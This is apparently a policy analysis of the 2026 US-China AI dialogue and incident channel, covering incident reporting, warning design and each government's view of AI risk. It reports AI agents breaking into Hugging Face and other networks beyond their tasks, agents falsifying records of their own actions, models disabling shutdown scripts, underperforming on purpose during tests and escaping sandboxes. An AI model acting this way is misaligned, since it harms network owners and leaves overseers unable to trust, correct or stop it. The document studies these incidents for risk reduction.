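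The trade talks gave the AI dialogue senior sponsors and a regular place to meet. They may also make the dialogue easier to interrupt, since a dispute over tariffs or chips could stop both sets of talks.

### Two texts and two accounts

The White House published its version of the agreement late on 25 September, and Xinhua published China's version the next day. The table compares the American text, as described in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

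| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI) | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is probably harmless among people who know that the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. But an official who received a warning about an "SI incident" might wonder whether it concerned an ordinary chatbot or something far more capable.

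The two governments also linked the agreement to different views of global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the channel reflected the narrower American approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main venue for governing AI but would stay in contact with Washington through the dialogue, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Neither position rules out a narrow channel for warnings.

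In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the American side wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them. China's public summary did not list these subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

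### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be allowed to take major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

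China's foreign ministry said more generally that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Both accounts could be accurate, since "human control" can include what Bessent described, but Beijing has not publicly committed to his version.

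Even Bessent's version contains two different rules, one about "any" military decision and one about "major" actions. The first would cover a program that sorts drone photographs, because the program takes part in military decisions, but the second might not. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Involving a person also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since people were in charge aboard the USS Vincennes when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

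The 2024 statement was narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting. This makes it the firmer of the two commitments, although neither comes with a way to check it.

The 2026 understanding could make it harder to send an honest warning that a military system acted by itself. If a government has promised that a person takes part in every major military action, sending that warning means admitting it broke the promise. This adds to C, which stands for what a government loses by talking in the earlier rule for answering a call. Warnings about civilian systems would not require this admission.

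### Whether the dialogue met in November

On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the next round. Taiwan's United Daily News later gave the date as 27 November and said officials were preparing the meeting within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the meeting as due that month. By early December, there was no public report that it had taken place and no published result.

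The two sides may have met quietly, as the American and Soviet navies did for years, and that would not be a bad sign. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami and could announce something there.

The public record shows that the two governments want a channel for serious incidents and that each should be able to warn the other promptly. It leaves out most of what an official on duty would need to know:

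- Which incidents call for a warning. Washington proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan, but has published no definition.
- Which office in each capital sends and receives messages, and whether anyone is there at night.
- Who may read a warning, and whether the receiving government may share it with its intelligence services or its own AI companies.
- How soon a reply is due.
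- What happens after the reply, for example whether the government that suffered the damage will hold off retaliating while both sides investigate.

The 2015 rules for the defense telephone link set a slow process, but they at least specify what a request should contain and when the other side should answer. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the new channel to a Cold War "red telephone". But the Moscow–Washington line had operators, equipment and an agreed format before anybody needed it.

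### How a warning would travel

Two incidents in 2026 help explain the interest in a channel. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) built on OpenAI models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the records of what they had done. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during internal training and testing. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

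Both cases involved an American company, and the foreign government affected was Australia's. As a US ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China might well have suspected one.

A warning about a similar incident between the United States and China would have to go through five steps:

1. The company that runs the AI system notices that something has gone wrong.
2. The company tells its own government.
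3. Officials judge whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
4. They send a message over the channel.
5. The other government confirms that the message is genuine, decides what it means and replies.

The September agreement covers only the last two. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

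### What companies must report

Neither country appears to have a national law requiring AI developers to report every serious incident of this kind. The most relevant reporting duties come from state law in the United States and mainly from cybersecurity rules in China.

| Rule | What sets off a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office, or in urgent cases police or another public safety agency |
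| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 to start in 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | A fairly serious network incident | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators | Internet regulators, sector regulators or police |
| China's generative AI measures of 2023 | Illegal content or illegal use | No fixed number of hours | The relevant regulators |

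On paper, then, Beijing should learn of serious trouble much sooner than Washington. A report under California's law doesn't go to the federal government first. American companies can also tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models before release by agreement with the main developers, but such reporting depends largely on the companies' cooperation.

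The definitions may leave out some of the incidents that matter most to the channel. When a system acts outside its operators' direction and they can't readily stop it, California's law counts the loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It counts a model's deception of its developer only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Chinese rules deal with damage to networks, so a developer whose agent had broken into a foreign network might conclude that it had nothing to report because its own network was undamaged. An intrusion that alarmed a foreign government could therefore go unreported in either country.

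Companies have their own reasons to delay reporting incidents, since an early report may turn out to be wrong and can bring lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could also help with incidents if developers had to show in advance that they could trace and stop their agents.

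Elmgren and Koh agree that weak domestic reporting in both countries could cause confusion, but they would set up the channel anyway because mature reporting systems might take too long to develop. That order is probably right, since negotiators can settle contacts and formats while both countries improve their domestic rules. Until those rules improve, the channel may carry few warnings, and each government will have to interpret the other's silence.

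### An agent in a hospital network

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent enters a Guangzhou hospital's network without being told to. At 2 a.m. local time, the hospital's patient records system stops working, and staff begin sending ambulances elsewhere.

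The hospital reports the failure within an hour. By 3 a.m. Chinese officials know about it and know that the traffic came from American servers. The company notices the problem at 6 a.m. and stops the agent at 7. Its engineers and lawyers spend five hours working out what happened, and American officials spend another four deciding what to say. The warning reaches Beijing at 4 p.m.

Chinese officials have had 13 hours to decide, without help from Washington, whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. They could assume it was an attack and retaliate, wait, or use the channel to ask whether the Americans knew what was going on. Bessent has described the channel mainly as a way for each side to warn the other, but questions from the side that has been hit may prove just as important, as a Russian officer's call did at Deir ez-Zor.

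When a warning comes, Chinese officials must again decide whether to believe it. Washington would say that a company's AI agent had caused the intrusion by accident and that the company had stopped it if that were true, but it might say the same if an intelligence agency had ordered the intrusion. Chinese officials can check whether the activity has stopped, but this wouldn't show that it was an accident, because a spy could stop too. A full list of the computers the agent reached would be better evidence, because Chinese technicians could compare it with what they had found, and a government that wanted to keep its access to the network would lose that access by sharing the list.

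A warning that arrives before anyone complains is worth more than a denial afterwards, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 40% chance that an intrusion is deliberate. It also thinks Washington would volunteer a warning 60% of the time after an accident, and 10% of the time after an attack, as a cover story.

| | Chance of an attack, in Beijing's view |
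|---|---|
| Before any message | 40% |
| After a prompt warning | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.36) = 10% |
| If no warning comes | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 60% |

Once a channel exists, silence can make an innocent government look guilty. Washington might be silent because the company hadn't told it anything. If Beijing knew that American companies reported slowly and so expected a warning after only 20% of accidents, silence would raise its suspicion only to about 43%, but a warning would lower it only to 25%. More reliable domestic reporting makes a warning more reassuring and silence more alarming, so a channel might do some harm if it leads governments to expect more than the companies can deliver.

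In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China could misread a technical event as an attack because they lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

### What AI adds to the problem

Some of these difficulties also arise with cyberattacks, where a guilty government can easily deny everything. An AI agent's operator may be its developer, a customer who gave it careless instructions, or a thief who copied the model. A state may have ordered the intrusion, but with AI agents it is also possible that nobody did. Anyone can run a model that has been released for download, so knowing which country it came from doesn't reveal who was using it.

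The developers are private companies that hold most of the evidence. In the hospital case, American officials would be repeating what the company had told them. They might be honest but wrong, and might have to send a correction. The problem is worse in a case like the Hugging Face incident, because agents that falsify records can mislead their own developer. A company would need logs that its agents can't alter before anyone could rely on its account.

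Agents also work quickly, and many copies can run at once. The defense telephone link allows a day just for accepting a call, and in that time an agent could finish what it was doing or move on to other networks. It makes sense to send a short first message as soon as the basic facts are known, such as which systems are affected and whether the agent is still active, and to leave the explanation for later. Officials may be uncomfortable sending a message with so little information about the cause.

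A forged warning could also persuade a government to ignore a real attack or shut down healthy systems. Forged text is even easier to produce than the faked videos that worried participants in the 2023 workshop. The two governments could agree on codes in advance and confirm important messages by a second route, such as their embassies. They would also want to keep the equipment off the public internet, in case the agent that caused the incident could interfere with the warning.

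Secrecy is harder to settle, because a useful warning may reveal that a company's safeguards failed or that the hospital's network has a weakness others could exploit. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how sensitive information is protected. If even one warning leaked, companies might share less the next time.

### Proposed designs and thresholds

The most developed public proposals come from IAPS. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives of both governments would lead a coordinating group. Subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would work under it on both military and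 civilian matters.

They modelled this on the talks between the two countries' navies under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The precedent is only moderately encouraging, given the talks' long suspension after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Reviewing incidents afterwards is still a good idea, as the American and Soviet navies found.

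Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, limited to technical facts and in regular use between emergencies. They would house it in civilian agencies because political disputes easily interrupt military contacts. It would cover dangers both countries face, such as malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models and misuse by non-state groups, but not attacks that clearly come from a state.

The State Department, which already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, could run the US side of the channel with technical help from CAISI. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration might also take the lead, since it has more technical knowledge and is close to senior leaders. Elmgren and Koh hope this would let a warning reach technical staff without first having to go up the political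 chain, which has been a problem with China's other links to the United States.

Elmgren and Koh don't want the channel to settle who was responsible for an incident, and they exclude attacks that are clearly the work of a state. This leaves a gap in the hospital case, because Chinese officials who receive a warning wouldn't know whether the intrusion belonged in the channel at all. It is still sensible to leave responsibility out of the first message, because technicians can agree on which computers to disconnect before anybody agrees on blame.

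Elmgren and Koh also expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly similar risks, because neither would then be doing the other a favour. This is close to the 2023 workshop's first condition, except that it leaves out common values.

Christian Ruhl's earlier proposal for a text-only hotline would suit AI incidents well, because technical details are easier to read than to take down over the telephone, and translators can check them. The proposal doesn't specify which incidents should prompt a message, and experts disagree. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Elmgren and Koh propose covering sudden events that endanger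 life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, which would exclude slow problems such as a model that gradually gets worse.

The table applies these thresholds to one real incident and two versions of the hospital case.

| Incident | Triolo | Chan | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model enters an Australian statistics service, with no sign that it reached patients' records | Yes | No | No |
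| An agent enters a hospital network, but everything keeps working | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An agent stops a hospital's records from working, and ambulances go elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the response is large enough |

Only Triolo's threshold would have covered the Australian incident. A low threshold like his gives officials practice and helps them catch intrusions early, but it could produce more messages than they can read carefully, and each would expose a company's mistake. With a high threshold, officials might never have used the channel before their first emergency.

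One option is to handle incidents according to how serious they are. Elmgren and Koh suggest three tiers, based on a distinction by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Officials could mention a harmless intrusion at a routine meeting and save urgent messages for incidents at hospitals and power stations. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

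None of this is official policy. Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, still runs the American side of the talks. His counterpart is a vice premier whose other business with him is trade. Neither government has announced a role in the channel for the State Department, CAISI, the Chinese foreign ministry or the Cyberspace Administration.

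## How Washington and Beijing judge AI risk, and how rivalry affects it

A warning about a runaway AI agent will do little good if the officials who receive it think such agents are a fantasy. Since 2025, Washington and Beijing have both published enough about AI risk for their views to be compared. Neither appears to have put probabilities on the dangers it names, so its actions are the best guide to how likely it thinks they are.

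China keeps a single list of AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and this is the third yearly version. The framework isn't binding, but regulators can judge companies against it, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

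A government that publishes such a list in both Chinese and English may be doing so partly to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer (2025) considered this possibility for the 2025 version in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* and concluded that its main audience was domestic. TC260 had released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to technical standards inside China. They also found that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice.

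The United States has no equivalent of China's list, which had nearly thirty risks in 2025. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Another order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). That order concentrates on one risk, cyberattacks. Security agencies will decide which models the scheme covers through a classified test of how well the models can carry out such attacks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

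### Where the two assessments meet

The two governments' views on AI risk are closest on weapons of mass destruction. In the 2025 framework, TC260 warned that terrorists and extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and wanted developers to keep such material out of training data. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also named these weapons among the risks of the most powerful models. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret setting, according to Asia Society.

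Both governments mainly blame third parties for this danger, so they can discuss it without accusing each other. They may still disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which Chinese developers increasingly promote. TC260 conceded in 2025 that such models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but it proposed little more than better assessment, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

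Washington and Beijing agree that AI is already making cyberattacks worse, but each worries about attacks from the other. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a list of six AI risks. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which machines find software flaws on an industrial scale and fight each other, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026). American officials worry about Chinese hackers inside American power, water and other critical infrastructure.

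Accidental attacks are different because Washington and Beijing both have reason to worry about them. TC260's 2026 framework describes an agent that has a legitimate task, oversteps the rules, forms its own intention to attack and breaks into somebody's system. It adds that serious cases could cause widespread incidents without warning. The Guangzhou hospital case fits this description almost exactly. OpenAI's agents also got into several US government web pages and the Australian statistics service, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

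Beijing's language has changed most on loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the 2024 framework treated it as a future possibility, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and that the 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence. China Daily quoted Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, as saying that a new principle in the 2025 version had to guard against runaway risks to human survival.

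By 2026 TC260 was treating part of this as having already happened. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, performed badly on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also says AI has begun to speed up its own development and that people should watch whether this outruns their control. Three Chinese agencies had already named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents in May 2026, and the government has since begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

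On paper, Beijing now takes loss of control more seriously than the White House does. The June order barely addresses it except in connection with cyberattacks. Much of the American worry comes from company researchers, state legislatures and Congress, where members have discussed developer audits, kill switches and even a ban on building superintelligence, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*.

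People within both countries disagree about how likely the worst case is. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies debate, and suggested developers might need to speed up so they could "also feel the risks", as quoted in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

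Xu's doubt already looks dated, since a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the British AI Security Institute's test sandbox in August. The two governments can exchange warnings without agreeing on the odds of extinction. The warnings could cover much smaller events, such as an agent leaving its sandbox and entering a foreign network, which officials in both capitals have now seen happen.

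Both governments also worry about military accidents. In September 2026 China's deputy representative at the UN, Sun Lei, urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. The understandings on human control reached in Lima and Shenzhen are further evidence of this worry. But Chen also writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and cites the American and Israeli war with Iran as proof. Although each government fears an accident, it also fears being too slow, which pushes it to give machines more tasks.

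Domestic stability comes first on Chen's list and barely appears in the American order. Chen fears that hostile forces will use faked video and automated accounts to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" against China. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. GCSP counts mass persuasion among four AI risks that "nobody disputes", but these two governments seem to disagree about it. The June order sets misinformation aside, and the old dispute over whether "information security" includes what people say online could easily return. If Beijing reported an American-made deepfake of a Chinese leader as an AI incident, Washington might regard it only as protected speech.

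Both governments are afraid of falling behind. Trump says the United States must beat China. TC260's list of safety risks includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools, next to faulty hardware and software. Chen has a similar entry. This shared fear is not a useful form of agreement, because whatever protects one government from falling behind makes the other more likely to do so.

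| Danger | Do they agree that it exists? | Do they agree on how likely it is? | Do they agree on who causes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Unclear, but both prepare for it | Mostly: terrorists and other non-state groups |
| Deliberate cyberattack | Yes | Yes, both think it is already happening | No, each suspects the other |
| Accidental attack by an agent | Yes | Roughly, since the incidents of 2026 | Mostly: faulty models and weak safeguards |
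| AI that people can't bring back under control | Beijing says so; Trump has denied it | No, and neither country agrees within itself | Unclear |
| Military accident | Yes | Unknown | Unclear |
| Domestic instability | Beijing gives it far more weight | No | No |
| Falling behind | Yes, each for itself | Both act as if it were likely | No, each blames the other |

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. His view deserves some weight because he talks to both groups, but it is one person's impression. It also concerns experts, who don't decide whether to use a hotline.

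In *超越二元论* (2025), the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian of Peking University sorts international AI relations by how high a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Qi argues that when the parties judge the level of risk differently, some become more willing to cooperate than others, and friction becomes more likely. This argument is close to the first condition of the 2023 workshop, though Qi is writing about much more than hotlines.

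### Disagreement inside each government

A Chinese official would have struggled to judge from Trump's remarks how worried Washington was about AI. On 14 September 2026, in a call with Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Trump said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. He added that critics were helping people who didn't want AI to succeed, possibly including China. Less than two weeks later, he agreed with Xi to set up a channel for AI incidents.

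In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called AI almost entirely positive but said people needed to be very careful with its bad elements. Veja reported that he opposed "globalist" regulation in the same speech, while Bloomberg reported the word as "robust". The difference matters a little because a president who objects only to global rules might still accept strict American ones.

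The remarks are more compatible than they first seem, because Trump consistently rejects anything that would slow American companies, and a channel for warnings doesn't slow them. But an adviser would have found it harder in September than in November to persuade the president to take a call about an escaped model seriously.

US agencies are divided too. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days into his job as head of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its model evaluations for now. According to Asia Society, CAISI knows how to test models but has no power to issue orders, while the security agencies have that power but less experience of testing.

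One American action does suggest real alarm. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, because it was worried that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Restricting a leading American product is expensive, and a government that only wanted to appear concerned would probably have chosen something cheaper.

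Beijing's officials don't all rank the dangers alike either. Chen's list of six risks doesn't include an AI system escaping control, yet the framework that TC260 published the next day opens with that concern. A minister responsible for catching spies thinks first about enemies, while regulators who supervise developers think more about faulty products. If the Ministry of State Security were the first to read an American warning, it might look for a hostile motive.

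*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, as telling a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount". Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, took almost the opposite view in Singapore in September, when he called the Hugging Face incident shocking and said that countries should put safety ahead of competition, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*.

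### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", so Beijing evidently thinks it can support safeguards while refusing to slow down.

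Its suspicion has a basis in the proposal itself. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and tighten controls on chip exports, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Both aims support a slowdown. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the Chinese catch up, and the American companies must then either speed up again or let less careful rivals overtake them. A large lead gives American companies time to be careful, and chip controls protect that lead.

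To Beijing, the same package looks like a way to preserve the current ranking, since the leading country pauses while the country behind loses the means to catch up. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" and compared it to a club whose membership rules were drafted before the guest list was announced. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reports that Chinese authorities also warned against using safety fears to justify unilateral trade barriers.

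The Chinese editorials wrongly treat the companies' proposal as Washington's. Trump opposed it the same day Beijing did, and said the United States had to win. So both governments rejected a slowdown, each partly because of the other. Their rejection doesn't weaken the case for an incident channel, since a government can want to develop AI quickly and still want to hear about accidents. It may even strengthen the case, because faster development with weak safeguards should produce more incidents.

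### Chips and distillation

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The existing rules restricted direct sales to China but did not prevent this. American officials argue that the chips could strengthen China's military and its AI. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

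The US Treasury and State departments helped to draft the controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese negotiators in the AI talks therefore discuss safety with Bessent, whose department is helping to limit China's access to computing power. According to the same article, Beijing blames the controls on divisions in the administration, which gives Xi a reason to stay close to Trump and not retaliate at once.

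The meeting went ahead, and in its public account China called for more coordination on AI risk without mentioning chips. Xi said the two sides should not let disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately escalate. The leaders talked about AI safety that week despite the chip dispute, but a harder test may come on 10 January 2027, when the trade truce between the two countries expires.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has caused a similar dispute. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard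 technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

These quarrels could disrupt the channel. If an American company found thousands of accounts copying its model's answers, Washington might report this through the channel as theft and an AI incident. Beijing might see the copying as ordinary business and resent the message. If the first few warnings were of this kind, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington was using the channel for trade complaints.

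Export controls on chips are hard to keep out of the conversation, because TC260 counts them as a safety risk. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the dialogue must not become a place where China offers more safety in exchange for more chips, and that the Americans should walk away if that is all China wants. He reasons, sensibly, that safety work takes a sustained effort that nobody makes well as a concession. But a Chinese negotiator could answer that China's list of AI risks includes Washington's own actions. An incident channel can avoid this argument more easily than a general dialogue can, because new export rules are announced publicly and nobody needs an urgent message to learn about them.

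### What a notice gives away

A useful warning exposes failed safeguards and weak networks, as in the hospital case. It also shows what the sender's model can do, and a detailed reply shows how quickly the affected government's technicians noticed the problem.

American secrecy rules make this worse. The score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" is classified because publishing it could reveal something about American cyber operations. American officials may therefore be unable to tell Beijing why they consider one escaped model dangerous and another harmless, though the two governments would need roughly that explanation to agree on a common threshold for warnings.

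Since the controls of 16 November, Chinese companies have had a new reason to stay silent. A company that reports where its agent was running might also reveal that it had used restricted American chips, for example in a Malaysian data centre. The report could protect a foreign hospital but also bring sanctions on the company. There is no public example of this, but any cautious company lawyer would consider the risk.

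A government can also use a rival's honest warning against it. Chen has already cited American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure, and an American admission that one had escaped would support that argument. A Chinese admission might persuade Congress to tighten controls on Chinese models. Neither government can be sure that the other won't later publicly cite facts shared to calm a crisis.

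The amount of detail matters a great deal, as the earlier rule for answering a call shows with another set of invented figures. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of escalating and escalation would do 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 100 units. A short notice, stating which systems the agent reached and that it has stopped, prevents 30% of that harm and reveals secrets worth 10 units to the sender, for a net gain of 20. A full technical account prevents 50% but reveals secrets worth 60, for a net loss of 10. A government will therefore send the short notice if that is allowed, but will send nothing if the only alternative is the full account.

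Officials may also overestimate how much secrecy they would lose by sending a warning. The victim of an intrusion usually has its own records, so it already knows part of what happened before the warning arrives. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face studied the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the more restricted American models were less useful for the work. A Chinese model thus helped examine an American system's actions without any communication between the two governments.

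### Whether rivalry rules out a channel or requires one

Some people think that two countries racing for the same technology will never warn each other honestly, because every warning helps the opponent. Others, including Sheehan, think the race is the reason to have a channel, since rivals might mistake an accident for an attack. Sheehan argues that without information, each side will assume the other is abandoning safety to win, and will race harder. He considers trust unrealistic and unnecessary. He thinks American officials can instead rely on their own analysis of China's interests and on confidence, gained from talks, that their counterparts understand a risk, which is often obvious in conversation.

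Both arguments are partly right, because rivalry affects several terms of the rule. It raises the chance that a government will misread an accident. It also means that governments lose more by sending messages and are less likely to believe the ones they receive. The table keeps the loss from escalation at 1,000 and uses invented figures for the rest.

| Relationship | Chance that the incident escalates | Share of the danger that talking removes | Expected benefit | Cost of talking | Net gain |
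|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 0.5% | 80% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wary rivals | 10% | 50% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Rivals who believe nothing they hear | 15% | 10% | 15 | 40 | −25 |

Allies gain little from a crisis channel because they are unlikely to fight anyway. Wary rivals gain the most. When rivals are more hostile than that, the danger is greatest, but a channel does little to reduce it because neither side believes the other's messages. Rivalry therefore makes a channel necessary but doesn't ensure that the other side will answer, as American callers found during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

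Rivals can still maintain a channel. Washington and Moscow were rivals when Johnson wrote to Moscow about the Liberty, and their officers later spoke daily during the war in Syria while supporting opposite sides. Unlike in those cases, much of the evidence about AI risk belongs to companies that compete with one another and with the other country's companies. They may worry that sharing it could help a competitor win customers.

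Judging by Shenzhen, the United States and China are probably still wary rivals. New chip controls, accusations of theft and public leaks of private warnings would all push them to disbelieve each other, even if both governments still feared AI accidents.

### Which dangers pass the threshold

Under the earlier rule, the two sides must agree that a danger exists, and a message about it must also seem worth sending despite the drawbacks. The table gives a rough judgement for particular events because officials would be answering a call about one of them, not about AI risk in general.

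| Event | Would both see danger? | Could a message help? | Main obstacle | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent damages the other country's network by accident | Yes | Yes, by listing what it reached and stopping it | Secrets about models, flaws and chips | Yes, probably |
| A terrorist group gets help with a weapon from a model | Yes | Yes, if the other side can close accounts or find the people | Exposure of intelligence sources | Yes, probably |
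| A military AI system attacks by mistake | Yes | Yes, if forces visibly stand down | Admitting that no person was in control | Doubtful |
| A model evades its developer and keeps spreading | Beijing probably; Washington less certainly | Yes, if both can block it | Doubt in Washington; secrets about the best models | Doubtful |
| One state attacks the other's network on purpose | Yes | Very little | The attacker already knows | No |
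| Faked videos cause political unrest in China | Beijing only | Very little | Disagreement about speech | No |
| One country falls behind in AI | Yes, each for itself | No | The other country wants this result | No |

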